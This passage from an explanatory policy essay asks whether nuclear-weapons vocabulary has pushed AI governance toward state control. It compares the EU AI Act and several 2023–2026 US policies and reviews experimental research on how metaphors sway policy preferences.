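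Hatz notes that the EU's AI Act draws on risk management from product safety rather than on nuclear governance. A company that sells a high-risk system, such as software for sorting job applications, must document it, check that it meets the requirements, and give it a CE mark, which is also used on toys and electrical appliances. In most cases the company does the check itself. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have further duties but don't need permission to release a model, though the European Commission can later order them to restrict or withdraw it.

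The EU's members also belong to Euratom, whose treaty gives a public body ownership of civilian plutonium. They could have used that treaty as a precedent for the AI Act. They chose the rules for consumer goods and machinery as their model instead, probably because the officials who drafted the Act worked on the single market and wanted AI products to move freely within it.

### More nuclear words, less control

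| Policy or proposal | Nuclear vocabulary | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | Five of the seven terms | No one; companies had to report |
| Gladstone report, 2024 | Central to the argument | A new licensing agency |
| EU AI Act, in force since 2024 | Little | The European Commission, after release |
| Amodei's proposal, June 2026 | Mostly about geopolitics and future systems | The government, after outside tests |
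| Commerce Department letter, June 2026 | Little or none in public accounts | The Commerce Department |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Little or none in public accounts | The company |

In these policies, heavier use of nuclear vocabulary did not bring stricter government control. Biden's order used most of the terms but was among the mildest policies, mainly requesting information from powerful developers. The Trump administration's Commerce Department took one of the strictest actions when it made a company withdraw two models, and it used hardly any nuclear language.

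Six cases can't settle whether the vocabulary led to state control, because they differ in much more than their words. Models in 2026 were far better at hacking than those of 2023, which is reason enough for a government to act more forcefully. Years of comparing AI to the bomb may also have led officials to think of a model as a weapon, so that by 2026 nobody needed to mention nuclear weapons to justify treating it as one. This effect would be hard to detect in the texts and nearly as hard to disprove.

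### What research on metaphors can show

In the 43 works under review, Hatz found that authors often use nuclear comparisons for purposes other than finding a rule or agency to copy. Some reason with nuclear concepts, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with deterrence. Others look for warnings, most commonly in the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international authority control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, seeing it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Nuclear comparisons can also expand people's sense of what is politically possible.

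This last use matters most for state control. The Baruch Plan grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American proposal for an international body to own or manage the world's dangerous nuclear materials and plants. Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived the idea of international control for advanced AI. A researcher who might hesitate to propose something so radical can point out that the American government once did. If nuclear vocabulary encourages public ownership, it probably does so by making such proposals respectable.

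But Hatz's review can't show whether any of this affects governments, because it covers only what researchers wrote. It also can't show what they would have recommended without the nuclear comparison, because it selected works that used it. Many of these works reject the comparison in part. Researchers who criticise an "IAEA for AI", for instance, use nuclear history to argue against it.

*AI is Like…* (2023), a report by Matthijs Maas, lists 55 analogies for AI, from a brain to a weapon, and considers what each might imply for policy. It also describes legal disputes over the internet and AI in which the choice of analogy affected the result. Such cases can be good evidence that an analogy influenced a decision when the decision-maker has to give reasons. If a judge writes that a website is like a newspaper and therefore deserves a newspaper's protection, a reader can trace the ruling to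 the analogy, though the judge may have picked it to justify a conclusion already reached. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic no such reasoning.

Only an experiment can change the word while holding everything else constant. In the best-known one, *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read about rising crime in an imaginary city called Addison. Some read that crime was a beast preying on the city and others that it was a virus infecting the city, but everyone saw the same crime figures. People who read about a beast were a little under 20 percentage points more likely to suggest tougher policing, while those who read about a virus were more inclined towards social reform. Hardly anyone mentioned the metaphor when explaining their choice, and most cited the figures.

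Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers could not reproduce the effect in four experiments, published in 2014, which added a version of the text with no beast or virus. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement however the text described it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first study, and reported new experiments in which the metaphors again had an effect. A 2017 review by Amber Boeynaems and colleagues found that studies analysing political texts tend to report that metaphors are powerful, while experiments give more mixed results.

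The version without a metaphor is especially relevant to AI. People who support government licensing after reading that a model could help terrorists build a weapon may be reacting to the danger rather than to the word "nonproliferation". Only a comparison with a plainly worded text could separate the two effects.

Markus Langer and colleagues showed in 2022 that people sometimes judged the same decision-making software differently depending on whether the researchers called it a computer program, an algorithm or artificial intelligence. The study did not cover who should control such software.

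A direct test would describe an AI model and its dangers to two groups of people, using nuclear terms with only one group, and ask both whether the government should own the model, license it or leave it to the company. A little over 100 people per group would be enough to reliably detect an effect as large as the original one in Addison, but detecting a difference of five percentage points would take about 1,600 per group. Researchers could recruit that many members of the public, but probably not that many officials who write AI policy. Officials may also be harder to sway because they know the subject and have lawyers to consult. An effect on the public would still matter because legislators listen to them, but it would have to pass through several more steps to influence an export order.

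Government records of particular decisions would be better evidence than a survey. The administration's confidential framework might show whether its drafters were thinking of uranium, aircraft or only hacking. The Commerce Department's files from the second week of June might show who first suggested an export order and what they compared the model to.
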